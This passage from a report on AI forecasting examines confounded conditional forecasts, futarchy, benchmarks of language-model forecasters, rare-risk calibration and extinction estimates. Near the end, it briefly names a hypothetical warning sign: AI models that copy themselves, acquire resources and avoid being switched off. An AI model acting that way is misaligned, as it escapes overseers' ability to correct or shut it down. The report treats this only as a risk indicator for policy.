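| Not dangerous | Not passed | 560 | 28 |

Harm occurs in 76.2 of the 380 futures with the law, or 20%, and in 58 of the 620 without it, or 9%. Both conditional forecasts are correct, but together they make the law appear to double the risk. This happens because Congress mostly acts when things are already bad. The dangerous state accounts for 63% of the futures with the law and 10% of those without it. Statisticians call the dangerous state a confounder because it makes both the law and the harm more likely.

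To find what the law does, we have to keep the chance of the dangerous state at 30% whether or not the law passes:

$$P(\text{harm}\mid do(\text{law})) = 0.3\times0.3+0.7\times0.03 = 11.1\%$$

$$P(\text{harm}\mid do(\text{no law})) = 0.3\times0.5+0.7\times0.05 = 18.5\%$$

The "do" means that someone causes the event, rather than that we observe it. In this sense, passing the law lowers the risk of harm by 7.4 percentage points. The plain forecast of harm is 13.4%, but the risk if nobody acts is 18.5%, and that is the figure to compare with a decision threshold.

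A confounder can also hide an effect completely. If Congress passed the law 42% of the time in the dangerous state instead of 80%, both conditional forecasts would be about 16%, though the law would work just as well. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide for users of the company's forecaster, advises that when the two forecasts come out nearly identical, the condition "does not actually bear on the outcome". That is right for someone who only wants to predict, but wrong for someone deciding whether to act. (The guide does send users with a decision to make to a different tool.)

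FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows this problem in a real model. It describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a US legislative pause on training frontier models before the end of 2026. The model's forecast for an AI-caused event with over $1 billion in damage was 62% if the pause happened and 8% if it didn't. It gave the pause itself a 1.5% chance. The gap came from its reasoning that only a severe shock, probably involving a disaster, could bring about a pause so quickly, not from an expectation that a pause would cause disasters.

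The 8% is still useful, because it implies that the overall risk if nobody pauses is between 7.9% and 9.4%, whatever would have happened without a pause in the 1.5% of futures that contain one. But the 62% describes only that 1.5%. A pause in the other 98.5% could prevent nearly every disaster or none, and the 62% would be the same.

### Decision markets

People who study prediction markets have argued about this for years. In his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson uses the example of moving troops. Traders in two markets bet on whether there will be a war. One market refunds every bet unless the troops move, and the other refunds every bet unless they stay. A lower price for a bet on war in the first market counts as advice to move them. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy.

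The prices are conditional forecasts, so they have the same fault. In the safety-law example, well-informed traders would price harm at 20 cents with the law and 9 cents without it, and a legislature that followed the market would reject a law that works. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, from 2015, uses the example of Hillary Clinton becoming president and a nuclear attack on the US. In the example, both depended on whether Kim Jong-un was still in power, so traders would have linked her election to an attack even though one would not cause the other.

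The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight made the same argument in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) and returned to it in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). A decision reveals things about the person who makes it, so a conditional price can misstate the decision's effect even though the outcome comes later and can't have caused the decision. If Tesla's chair fired Elon Musk, traders might take it as confirming a rumour that she wanted to ruin him, and expect her to damage the company next. The share price conditional on the firing would then be low even if a new chief executive would do a better job.

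Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve this either. Dynomight imagines two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 for heads, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, and buyers of the other coin get their money back. Coin A is the better choice. But suppose everyone learns which kind of coin B is shortly before trading ends. Someone who paid $x$ for coin B then collects $1 if it is the heads coin and gets $x$ back if it isn't, so they break even when

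$$x = 0.59 + 0.41x,$$

or $x$ = $1. Coin B is therefore worth far more than 60 cents to a trader, although it is the worse coin. A user of the prediction site Manifold set up this market, as *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* recounts, and traders did bid coin B well above coin A.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices go wrong in this way but thinks the problem is avoidable. The bias occurs when new information arrives after the market sets a price but before anyone decides. So the organiser should let insiders trade, announce exactly when the decision will come, and decide immediately after reading the price. In the Manifold experiment, prices did become accurate once traders knew what coin B was. This seems a good answer for a company board willing to follow the price. It is less helpful for Congress, where hundreds of people vote on information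 they don't trade on.

As another remedy, Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise go through. A reader replied that the market would also have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the safety-law example shows why. If Congress randomly dropped 5% of the laws it was about to pass, the forecast of harm without the law would rise only from 9% to 10%, because ordinary rejections would still far outnumber the random ones. Counting only the random rejections gives 33%, against 20% where the law passed. That comparison is fair and correctly shows the law cutting the risk by two fifths. Congress won't reject laws at random, but a grantmaker could choose at random among applications it finds equally good.

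### Nobody can score the road not taken

A causal forecast about a law predicts what will happen if Congress passes it and what will happen if Congress doesn't. Only one of those predictions can ever be checked against the outcome, so nobody can score the forecast of the difference between them, which is what the legislator wants to know.

A leaderboard that scores the other half can even rank the more useful forecaster lower. Suppose one forecaster gives the causal answers, 11.1% with the law and 18.5% without, and another gives the conditional answers, 20% and 9%. The outcomes will match the second forecaster's numbers, because Congress will have passed the law mainly in dangerous futures. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by about 0.008, roughly five times what Alur and colleagues gained from their supervisor model.

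Randomized experiments avoid this problem. When researchers choose at random who gets a treatment, the people with and without it are alike on average, so the conditional and causal answers are the same and an ordinary score also measures the accuracy of the causal answer. Computer games avoid the problem too, because someone can reload a game and play on from the same point with one thing changed.

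### How well language models do

The original *ForecastBench* asked models for the probabilities of pairs of events, such as a record high for the stock market together with a recession, and they did significantly worse than on single events. Conditional forecasts are derived from these joint probabilities. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions directly in about late 2025 and found the same weakness, apparently because the models didn't fully understand what a conditional question was asking. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. A proper benchmark was then a few months away.

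Three of the institute's researchers, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), have started testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations build cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, they give a model a report on a game at turn 60 and ask, for instance, whether a civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The researchers can then copy the saved game, make one change and let the computer play it out. In pilots, they switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. All nine models forecast the altered game better when told about the change than when not, with average gains between 0.013 and 0.062.

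That is a low bar, since a model can clear it by moving its forecast in the right direction even if it gets the size of the effect badly wrong. In a separate check on Claude Opus 4.5, a dummy condition barely altered its Brier score (0.169 against 0.165), but telling it about the switch to a republic raised the score to 0.360, much worse than answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was reacting to the change rather than the word "if". The result also shows that a model's forecasts can become less accurate when it reacts to an intervention.

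They call these pilots demonstrations, and the most relevant test has yet to be done. It would compare games in which a civilization became a republic on its own with games in which the researchers made it one, and check whether models answer differently in the two cases. Even then, the results might not carry over to AI companies, because Freeciv has fixed rules that a model may have read about, and nobody has written down the rules for how AI companies respond to a new law.

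The best results come from real experiments. The economist Eva Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised, and asked how large the effects would be. One question was how a pricing scheme would change the share of a shop's visitors who bought something. The models had no search tools, and the results came out after their training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had an average squared error of 0.021 squared standard deviations. Predicting no effect every time would have scored 0.040, and predicting the average effect from the other papers would have scored 0.035. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models the ranges contained it 75–83% of the time.

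So language models can make useful causal forecasts, at least about experiments like these. Vivalt notes that the sample favours studies with detailed plans, which may be the easiest to forecast. A law on frontier AI also differs from these experiments because it happens once, to a whole industry, and much of its effect depends on how companies and rival countries respond.

### What consistency checks can catch

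Even without outcomes, a user can check whether a forecaster's answers fit together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on ten rules of probability. One of them says that a plain forecast must be the weighted average of the two conditional ones:

$$P(H) = P(H\mid L)\,P(L) + P(H\mid \text{not }L)\,(1-P(L)).$$

For the safety law, this is 0.20 × 0.38 + 0.09 × 0.62, or about 13%. A forecaster that gives those conditional answers but puts the overall risk of harm at 30% has made a mistake somewhere.

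Models that broke such rules less often also tended to be more accurate. For some rules, including those on conditional probabilities, the correlation was above 0.9. But when Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, the forecasts still broke other rules and were no more accurate. Consistency therefore seems to result from good forecasting more than it causes it.

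Inconsistency remained common in 2026. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about share prices and calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against their answers. It ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked. One model gave 40% and 38% to two outcomes that couldn't both happen, but 82%, rather than 78%, to getting one or the other. The inconsistency was worse when questions linked two companies or several days. It was also worse when they included a real news headline, which is a concern for systems that rely on news searches. Irrelevant details could increase it tenfold.

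*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, from November 2026, has the most promising fix for inconsistent forecasts. Its method generates related versions of each question, such as its opposite, and a small trained model reads the forecaster's reasoning on all of them and revises the answers together. This cut inconsistency by 82–90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the written reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. A user can do something similar by reading the explanations behind two conflicting forecasts before deciding which to change. The method covers opposites, sets of alternatives and events that imply one another, but not conditional forecasts.

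None of these checks can detect a confounder. The forecasts of 20% and 9% are perfectly consistent, and they still point the wrong way.

### Conditioning on many variables

Alexander describes a proposal for turning conditional forecasts into causal ones. Decision-makers would ask for the probability of harm with and without the law under every combination of background conditions, such as whether there has been a recent disaster or a recession. They would then compare futures that differ only in the law. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, far too many for people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company does something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

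Adjusting for common causes gave the right answer in the safety-law calculation because the list of causes was complete and we knew the state of AI exactly. Suppose the forecaster can't observe the dangerous state and instead uses a sign of it, such as a public incident, which appears in 80% of dangerous futures and 20% of the others. Adjusting for the sign gives a 17% risk with the law and 11% without, so the law still looks harmful. If the sign is right 95% of the time, the risk is 12.9% with the law and 14.8% without, so the law looks helpful, but its estimated effect is only about a quarter of the true one. In AI policy, the worst common causes are likely to be hard to observe, such as what officials have seen in a classified briefing.

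Adding variables to the list can also make the comparison misleading. If the law works by making companies test their models for longer, comparing futures with the same amount of testing leaves out the law's benefit. The list should include things that come before the decision and influence it, but not the decision's consequences. A forecaster told to control for everything relevant may well include both.

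The probabilities also become less reliable. The 1,024 combinations have an average probability of about 0.1%, and many will describe situations that have never occurred. Murphy's system gives no probability below 2%, so its probabilities for the 1,024 combinations would add up to at least 2,048%.

FutureSearch has a simpler method, which it calls decision forecasts. It tells its forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to forecast the outcome under each option, including how other people would react. The company says this works if one person is deciding, supplies the context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Grantmaking fits these conditions well, and *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* describes applying the method to 18 grant proposals, each at three funding levels. The method is poorly suited to legislation, and FutureSearch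 says it hasn't fixed its own example of the training pause. The company calls the forecaster validated, but its track record is on ordinary forecasts and doesn't show that its estimates of grants' effects are right.

### Building a causal forecast

The staff of the government deciding whether to impose a 60–90 day wait on AI companies should draw a diagram of causes before they ask the forecaster anything. They write down what might lead a government to impose the wait and would also affect the chance of a catastrophe, such as an alarming incident or secret evidence about a new model. They draw an arrow from each of these causes to the wait and another to the catastrophe. They put what the wait would change, such as the time spent on testing, on the other side of the diagram and leave it out of the conditions in their question to the forecaster. They should include two or three important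 causes rather than a long list of doubtful ones.

The staff then ask for each component separately: the chance of each background state, the chance of the wait in each state, and the chance of catastrophe in each state with and without the wait. This is now practical. *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* put 33 critical questions, some of them conditional, to AI forecasters during a dispute in June 2026, when a human crowd would have taken weeks. The question should also say why the wait happens, or the model will assume a reason, as Opus 5 did with its shock. One way to do this is to compare a bill that passes by one vote with one that fails by one vote, since the state of the world is likely to be much the same in both cases.

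Next, the staff check that the components are consistent with the forecaster's direct forecasts. In the safety-law example, the components imply a 38% chance of the law and a 13.4% chance of harm. The staff can ask for those two probabilities in a fresh session. If the forecaster gives 25% for harm, they should read its reasoning for both the components and the direct forecast to find out what it left out. They will eventually be able to score the direct forecasts, but never the estimated effect.

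An estimated effect can pass this check and still be wrong. Suppose the dangerous state made no difference, and the law itself raised the risk from 9% to 20%, perhaps by driving research into secrecy. The plain and conditional forecasts would be the same as before, but the government should now oppose the law. We can tell these two explanations apart only with the drawing and some outside evidence.

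The outside evidence could come from experiments. An AI company could randomly choose which of its minor model updates get two extra weeks of testing, ask the forecaster beforehand how many more faults the testers will find, and compare the forecast with the result. Past policy changes are a weaker but broader source. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) shows how to set up such a test, using five changes to a fact-checking scheme on the Chinese social network Weibo. The researchers used data from before each change to estimate what would have happened without it. They then asked language models and 12 people whether activity would be higher than, lower than or about the same as that estimate. A forecaster who always said "higher" would have been right on 16 of the 40 questions. The right answers depend on the researchers' own estimates, and 40 questions about five changes contain much less information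 than 40 separate cases.

For AI laws there may be only a handful of comparable cases, such as safety rules in aviation or medicine, and their effects may differ. The government should then consider the whole range of effects instead of settling on one number. If comparable rules cut harm by anywhere from 10% to 60%, the law in the example would lower the risk from 18.5% to somewhere between 16.7% and 7.4%. If the law is worth passing at both ends of that range, the government can go ahead without a better causal forecast. If it is worth passing only at the 60% end, the government will probably learn more from a small trial than from another thousand forecasts.

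## Rare disasters and distant dates

A small trial can show whether a safety rule reduces faults that testers find every week, but not whether it prevents a disaster that has never happened. Forecasters give many AI disasters a probability of around 1% or far less, often over several decades. Language-model forecasters have built their records on questions that close within months, and a good record on those questions is little evidence of whether a 1% forecast should have been 0.1%.

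### Telling 1% from 0.1%

Suppose two forecasters answer the same long list of questions about unrelated events, each of which has a 1% chance of happening. One always says 1% and the other always says 0.1%. The forecaster whose number is closer to the share of events that happen gets the better Brier score, so the 1% forecaster does better if that share is above the midpoint, 0.55%.

The expected share is 1%, which is 0.45 percentage points above the midpoint. Luck moves the actual share around, with a standard error (its typical distance from 1%) of √(0.01 × 0.99/n) over n questions. If the gap of 0.45 points is two standard errors, the better forecaster has about a 98% chance of getting the better score. That requires

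$$n = \frac{4\times0.01\times0.99}{0.0045^2}\approx 1{,}960.$$

The logarithmic score needs fewer questions because it punishes the 0.1% forecaster harder when an event happens. Each event that happens puts the 1% forecaster ahead by ln 10, or 2.303. Each one that doesn't happen puts them behind by ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905. These balance when 0.39% of the events happen. The gap is now 0.61 points, and

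$$n = \frac{4\times0.01\times0.99}{0.00609^2}\approx 1{,}070.$$

Testing how well forecasters judge rare risks takes many questions, all about unlikely events. FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament had only 297 questions of all kinds. Even with 300 questions about 1% risks, the better of two forecasters would have the worse Brier score about a fifth of the time.

It takes fewer resolved forecasts to catch a forecaster whose probabilities are ten times too low. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 500 events a 0.1% chance. If that is right, three or more of them will happen only 1.4% of the time. If the real chance is 1%, three or more will happen 88% of the time. But most vendors could not show even 500 resolved forecasts of such unlikely events.

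The mistake barely changes the Brier score, but it may change the decision. Forecasting 0.1% for a 1% risk adds 0.000081 to the expected score, the same as forecasting 50.9% for a fair coin toss. Suppose a company could halve the chance of a $10 billion disaster with a $20 million safeguard. By the threshold formula, the safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 0.4%. It prevents an expected loss of $50 million if the risk is 1%, but only $5 million if the risk is 0.1%. If the risk is 1% and the company believes the 0.1% forecast, it will skip the safeguard and be $30 million worse off on average.

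### Caps and floors

Many bots never give a probability below some minimum or above some maximum. Murphy's system, for example, never goes below 2%. In FutureEval's fall 2025 season, 38% of the prize-winning bots capped their forecasts, and they tended to score higher than the other winners. The caps may not have been the reason, since Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best?* found no relationship between capping and scores among 41 bots in spring 2026. Metaculus itself accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

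Capping forecasts makes sense for a bot in a tournament because the bot occasionally misreads a question and the organizers occasionally record the wrong answer. Under a logarithmic score, one confident forecast that counts as wrong can cancel the gains from many good ones. Paleka and colleagues worked through a case in which real chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% and a small share of outcomes are recorded wrongly. If that share is 1%, their formula gives a best minimum forecast of about 2%, even for a forecaster who knows every real chance exactly.

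In disaster planning, a 2% forecast from such a bot might reflect a true risk of one in fifty or one in a million. The company with a 0.4% threshold would buy a safeguard against every disaster it asked about.

Limiting the score, rather than the forecast, causes the opposite problem. Developers who train a model with the logarithmic score may limit the penalty, because otherwise the model would receive an infinite penalty if an event it thought impossible happened. *AlphaBet* (2026) considers a limit that treats any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1% when the event happens, and proves that honest forecasts no longer earn the best expected score. The same formula implies that a model can improve its expected score by rounding any risk below about 0.27% down to zero. *AlphaBet* rewards its own forecaster with the Brier score, which needs no such limit.

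Training can change how often a model gives low probabilities, even when the reward is sound. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of one model with different scoring rules and tested them on 965 new questions. The trained versions were better calibrated overall than the original and gave low probabilities much more often. Overall calibration is not enough to judge whether the forecasts below 1% were right, because so few of those events happen.

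A buyer should ask for the lowest probability the system can report and for the original forecast before any limit was applied. If the vendor can't supply the original forecast, the buyer should treat a forecast at that minimum as meaning only "unlikely" and leave it out of any calculation.

### When fast growth stops

Some disasters depend on how large a quantity becomes, such as the number of people infected. A forecaster can then give a range instead of a single probability, and the extremes of the range matter most. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave about 28 models the first 12 weeks of measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962 and asked for ranges of later case numbers. More capable models did better two weeks ahead (a correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

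The stronger models recognised the exponential growth and extended it. They raised the top of their forecast range but left the bottom roughly where it was, so when an ordinary outbreak peaked and faded, the top was far too high. In artificial data with steady growth and a similar sudden drop, stronger models did better, as they usually do. The problem seems to occur only when there is both accelerating growth and a break in the trend.

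A yes-or-no test can miss problems with a model's full forecast range. In the Freeciv strategy games that Lee and colleagues used for causal forecasts, the stronger models had better Brier scores on whether a quantity would pass a single threshold, but their full forecast ranges were worse at long horizons. Recognizing that a trend might break didn't always help. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, but still extrapolated the trend, giving a central forecast about seven million times too high.

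The models were given only a list of numbers, usually unlabeled, and no news. Telling them that a series showed Covid cases in a named country removed the problem, but identifying the hyperinflation data did not. A system that can search for information may therefore do better, but users shouldn't assume that it will. A user forecasting the number of AI-enabled cyberattacks in 2030 should ask for the chances of passing several thresholds, including some that seem absurdly high. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) describes how to check such forecasts afterwards by testing calibration separately on extreme outcomes.

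### The shortage of long-range results

Hardly any forecasts made decades ahead by people with known track records have resolved, and language models haven't existed long enough for any of theirs to have resolved. The most relevant collection is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The next group resolves in 2030. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* set out a plan to compare accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050, so the most important comparison won't be possible until 2050.

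On the 38 questions, individual superforecasters and experts did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

The people who did best on these questions disagree about extinction, so their views can't substitute for the missing record. Correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* likewise found no clear link between accuracy about 2025 and beliefs about when human-level AI will arrive.

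We can't apply a standard correction to low probabilities, because they can be too high or too low. People generally overestimate rare events, according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022). But the tournament's superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%.

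### Estimates of extinction

The same tournament produced the best-known estimates of the risk that AI will kill most or all of humanity. Hadshar gives the median estimates for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. "Catastrophe" means that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" includes any outcome that leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| AI causes, by the end of | Superforecasters | AI experts |
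|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe, 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe, 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction, 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction, 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of argument, with prizes for persuading others, barely closed the gap between superforecasters and experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 had started at 0.5% and the experts' at 6%. The experts halved their estimate, but it was still eight times the superforecasters', compared with 12 times at the start. Karger doubted that even this convergence was statistically solid.

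Different expectations about the speed of AI explain only part of the gap. Hadshar reports that when participants were told to assume human-level AI by 2070, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. In a later project, the institute had about 11 people from each side spend 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group stayed at about 25% for a disaster by 2100 and the sceptics at about 0.1%. Much of their disagreement is about when the danger will arrive, since the groups gave 40% and 30% to a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years.

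The wording around a question can affect the answer more than any argument. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning (about one in 300,000), and asked again. The new median was one in 30 million. Some of them seem to have picked the lowest odds on the list, because when the institute removed those, several chose the new lowest. The second answer therefore isn't clearly better than the first, but the median fell by a factor of 600,000 in one sitting, so the first answer wasn't a firm belief.

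A user can run the same test on a language-model forecaster for a few cents by asking for the risk in two separate sessions, once with a list of known odds and once without. A big difference means the number comes largely from the prompt. A small difference is weaker evidence of a stable estimate than it looks, because the system may find the tournament's published medians online and stay near them both times. For the same reason, agreement with the superforecasters isn't independent support.

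### Whether such probabilities belong in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not act on these estimates. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in three ways, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

One way to estimate a risk is to look at similar past events, as a car insurer does. But extinction from AI has no good reference class. We can learn very little from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

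Another way to estimate the risk of a rare disaster is to use a tested theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a human catastrophe, but they can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics linking size to frequency and damage. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies and governments will behave.

The remaining way to justify such a forecast is to appeal to the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and announces that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the announcement, because skill at predicting elections doesn't obviously carry over. They also say that scoring rules hardly penalise people who overstate tiny risks. They calculate that detecting a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1% would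 take about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score.

Those two figures are much larger than the ones for telling 1% from 0.1% because Narayanan and Kapoor have the forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Differences between the questions then hide the differences between the forecasters, and only one question in a hundred is about a risk below 1%. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 120,000 would be enough with the Brier score, by the two-standard-error test. A tester could need even fewer by asking only about unlikely events. If someone gives 1% to 300 unrelated events and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, since that would happen only 5% of the time if each risk really were 1%.

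So overstating small risks is easier to detect than they suggest. Their alien example still holds, because being well calibrated on 300 ordinary long shots is no evidence that a forecaster can estimate the risk of extinction.

They also argue on moral grounds that when a state restricts what people may do, for example by stopping companies from publishing their models, it owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. In their view, an unexplained number doesn't meet that standard. They limit the argument to public policy and don't object to private bodies using such forecasts, for example a company or a grantmaker deciding how to spend its own money.

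The usual reply is that every policy assumes a probability. A government that refuses to spend $20 million to halve the chance of a $10 billion disaster is acting as if the risk were below 0.4%. Karger argues that policy debates already rest on unspoken forecasts, and that stating them makes it easier to see where people disagree. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a related point about its claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If the risk is too uncertain to estimate, it's hard to see how they can be confident in that claim.

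Evidence also suggests that people lose useful information when they replace small probabilities with words. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes Barbara Mellers and Jeffrey Friedman on a study in which vague phrases and coarse categories made geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Friedman said the gains from precise numbers were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities. However, forecasters can learn from a long history of atrocities, so this evidence supports precise numbers for cyberattacks much more strongly than for extinction.

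A wide range of estimates can still be enough to choose between options. The tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 between several threats to humanity. The superforecasters and the experts both gave the largest share to AI, even though their estimates of extinction risk differed roughly tenfold. But the answer depended on the sum. By the end, the superforecasters would have put more of a $50 billion budget into nuclear risk.

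Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a single estimate of extinction risk shouldn't justify a costly law. Their own advice also uses probabilities, since they recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. But requiring every precaution to help even when the danger is negligible goes too far, because it would rule out fire brigades and flood barriers.

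### Testing a choice against a tenfold error

Karger suggests checking whether a decision stays the same if the probability is 3% instead of 0.3%. Suppose a company is about to release a model that might contribute to a disaster costing $100 billion. The figures here are invented. The last two columns show the expected benefit minus the cost.

| Option | Cost | Share of loss averted | Threshold | Result at 0.3% | Result at 3% |
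|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | $10 million | 10% | 0.1% | +$20 million | +$290 million |
| A month of outside testing | $500 million | 30% | 1.7% | −$410 million | +$400 million |
| Shelving the model | $20 billion | 100% | 20% | −$19.7 billion | −$17 billion |

Whichever estimate is right, the company should at least add the monitoring and shouldn't shelve the model. Only the decision about the month of testing depends on the estimate. Since nobody can settle the estimate soon, the company might do better to look for a cheaper test. A week of testing that cost $50 million and averted 20% of the loss would have a threshold of 0.25%, so it would be worth doing at both ends of the range.

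A tenfold allowance is modest. Narayanan and Kapoor note that estimates from an AI expert in the upper part of the tournament's range and a superforecaster in the lower part were at least a hundred times apart. The size of the loss needs the same treatment as the probability. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live will value preventing extinction so highly that every option passes the test at any probability, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Decision-makers who don't accept that valuation should say what loss they are using.

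### Nearer warning signs

A forecaster with a good short-term record can help predict events that would come before a disaster. The company could ask whether outside testers will find within six months that its next model can copy itself to other computers, instead of asking for the chance of a catastrophe by 2050. The shorter-term question will resolve, and the forecast will probably be in a range where the forecaster has a record.

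A proxy for a disaster has to be connected to it, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warns that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. In a later project, worried and sceptical participants searched for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. The best one was expected to narrow their 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

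That is a poor result for anyone hoping to settle the argument, but a sign can still be a useful trigger for a decision. One possible sign was a finding by an independent group such as METR that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance and said it would raise their own estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. That would put them above the 0.4% threshold in the earlier example of the $20 million safeguard. A company whose staff disagree about the risk today could still agree in advance to buy the safeguard if METR publishes such a finding.

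For some harms, near misses are common enough to support a statistical estimate like the one for asteroids. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each of 100 to 1,000 test queries, then uses the highest probabilities to predict how often much higher ones will appear once many more people use the model. It can do this even if no test query reached the probability considered dangerous. Its average error was about 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for a more conventional curve. The method suits repeated behaviour by one model. It assumes users will send the same sort of queries as the testers, and it doesn't predict what anyone will do with the harmful answers.

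Breaking a disaster into steps also produces questions whose probabilities are in a more familiar range, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Hadshar describes an estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, which multiplies chances of 65%, 80%, 40% and 65% to reach about 14% for an AI catastrophe by 2070. Someone who thought each of the four steps a third less likely would get 2.7%, about a fifth of Carlsmith's estimate.

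### Steps that can be reversed

When an estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, the ability to change course is worth paying for. A company can withdraw a model that turns out to have a dangerous ability if it runs the model only on its own computers, but not if it has published the weights (the numbers that make the model work). Suppose publishing would earn $50 million more, but a dangerous ability discovered later would cause $10 billion of harm if the weights were public and $1 billion if the company could withdraw the model. Keeping the model on its own computers is then the better choice if the chance of such a discovery is above about 0.6%, which is $50 million divided by the $9 billion difference in harm.

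So the probability still matters even when reversible steps are available. This company should publish if the probability is 0.3% but not if it is 3%. It could delay publication for six months and watch for the warning signs, which would be a smaller loss than never publishing.

Governments can do the same with a rule that expires after a year unless the legislature renews it. They should check that the rule's effects are temporary too, because a small company that closes during that year won't reopen when the rule lapses. Being able to reverse a decision also helps only if there is time to do so. If the first clear sign of danger could be the disaster itself, a plan to withdraw the model later offers very little protection, and the company releasing it has to decide on the precaution before release, using the whole range of estimates.

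## Forecasts that change events and forecasts that others can distort

Once officials publish a forecast of a disaster or act on it, people react, and their reactions can change the chance of the disaster. This report has so far treated forecasts as having no effect on events, which is fair while they stay private. Other people may try to change the forecast itself, because they gain if an agency believes a particular number.

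### A warning that lowers the risk

Suppose a government publishes a forecaster's estimate of the chance that hackers using AI will shut down a large hospital network this year. (The figures are invented.) If hospitals hear of no danger, the chance is 40%. The higher the published figure $p$, the more precautions they take, so the true risk becomes

$$r = 0.4 - 0.6p.$$

The government announces a 40% risk. Hospitals respond, and the risk falls to 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4, or 16%. If the government corrects its forecast to 16%, hospitals relax and the risk rises to about 30%. Announcing 30% lowers it to 22%. The corrections gradually settle at 25%, the only forecast that matches the risk that results from announcing it.

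If the government kept announcing 40% in cases like this, only 16% of the events would happen, and an auditor checking calibration would call the forecaster alarmist even though the warnings had worked. The auditor should therefore score forecasts that people acted on separately. The 40% is still the figure to compare with the decision threshold, so the government needs its forecaster to estimate both the risk if nobody hears a warning and the risk once the warning is public.

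*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem of forecasts that change events to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. But in 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one possible forecast will still be true after publication.

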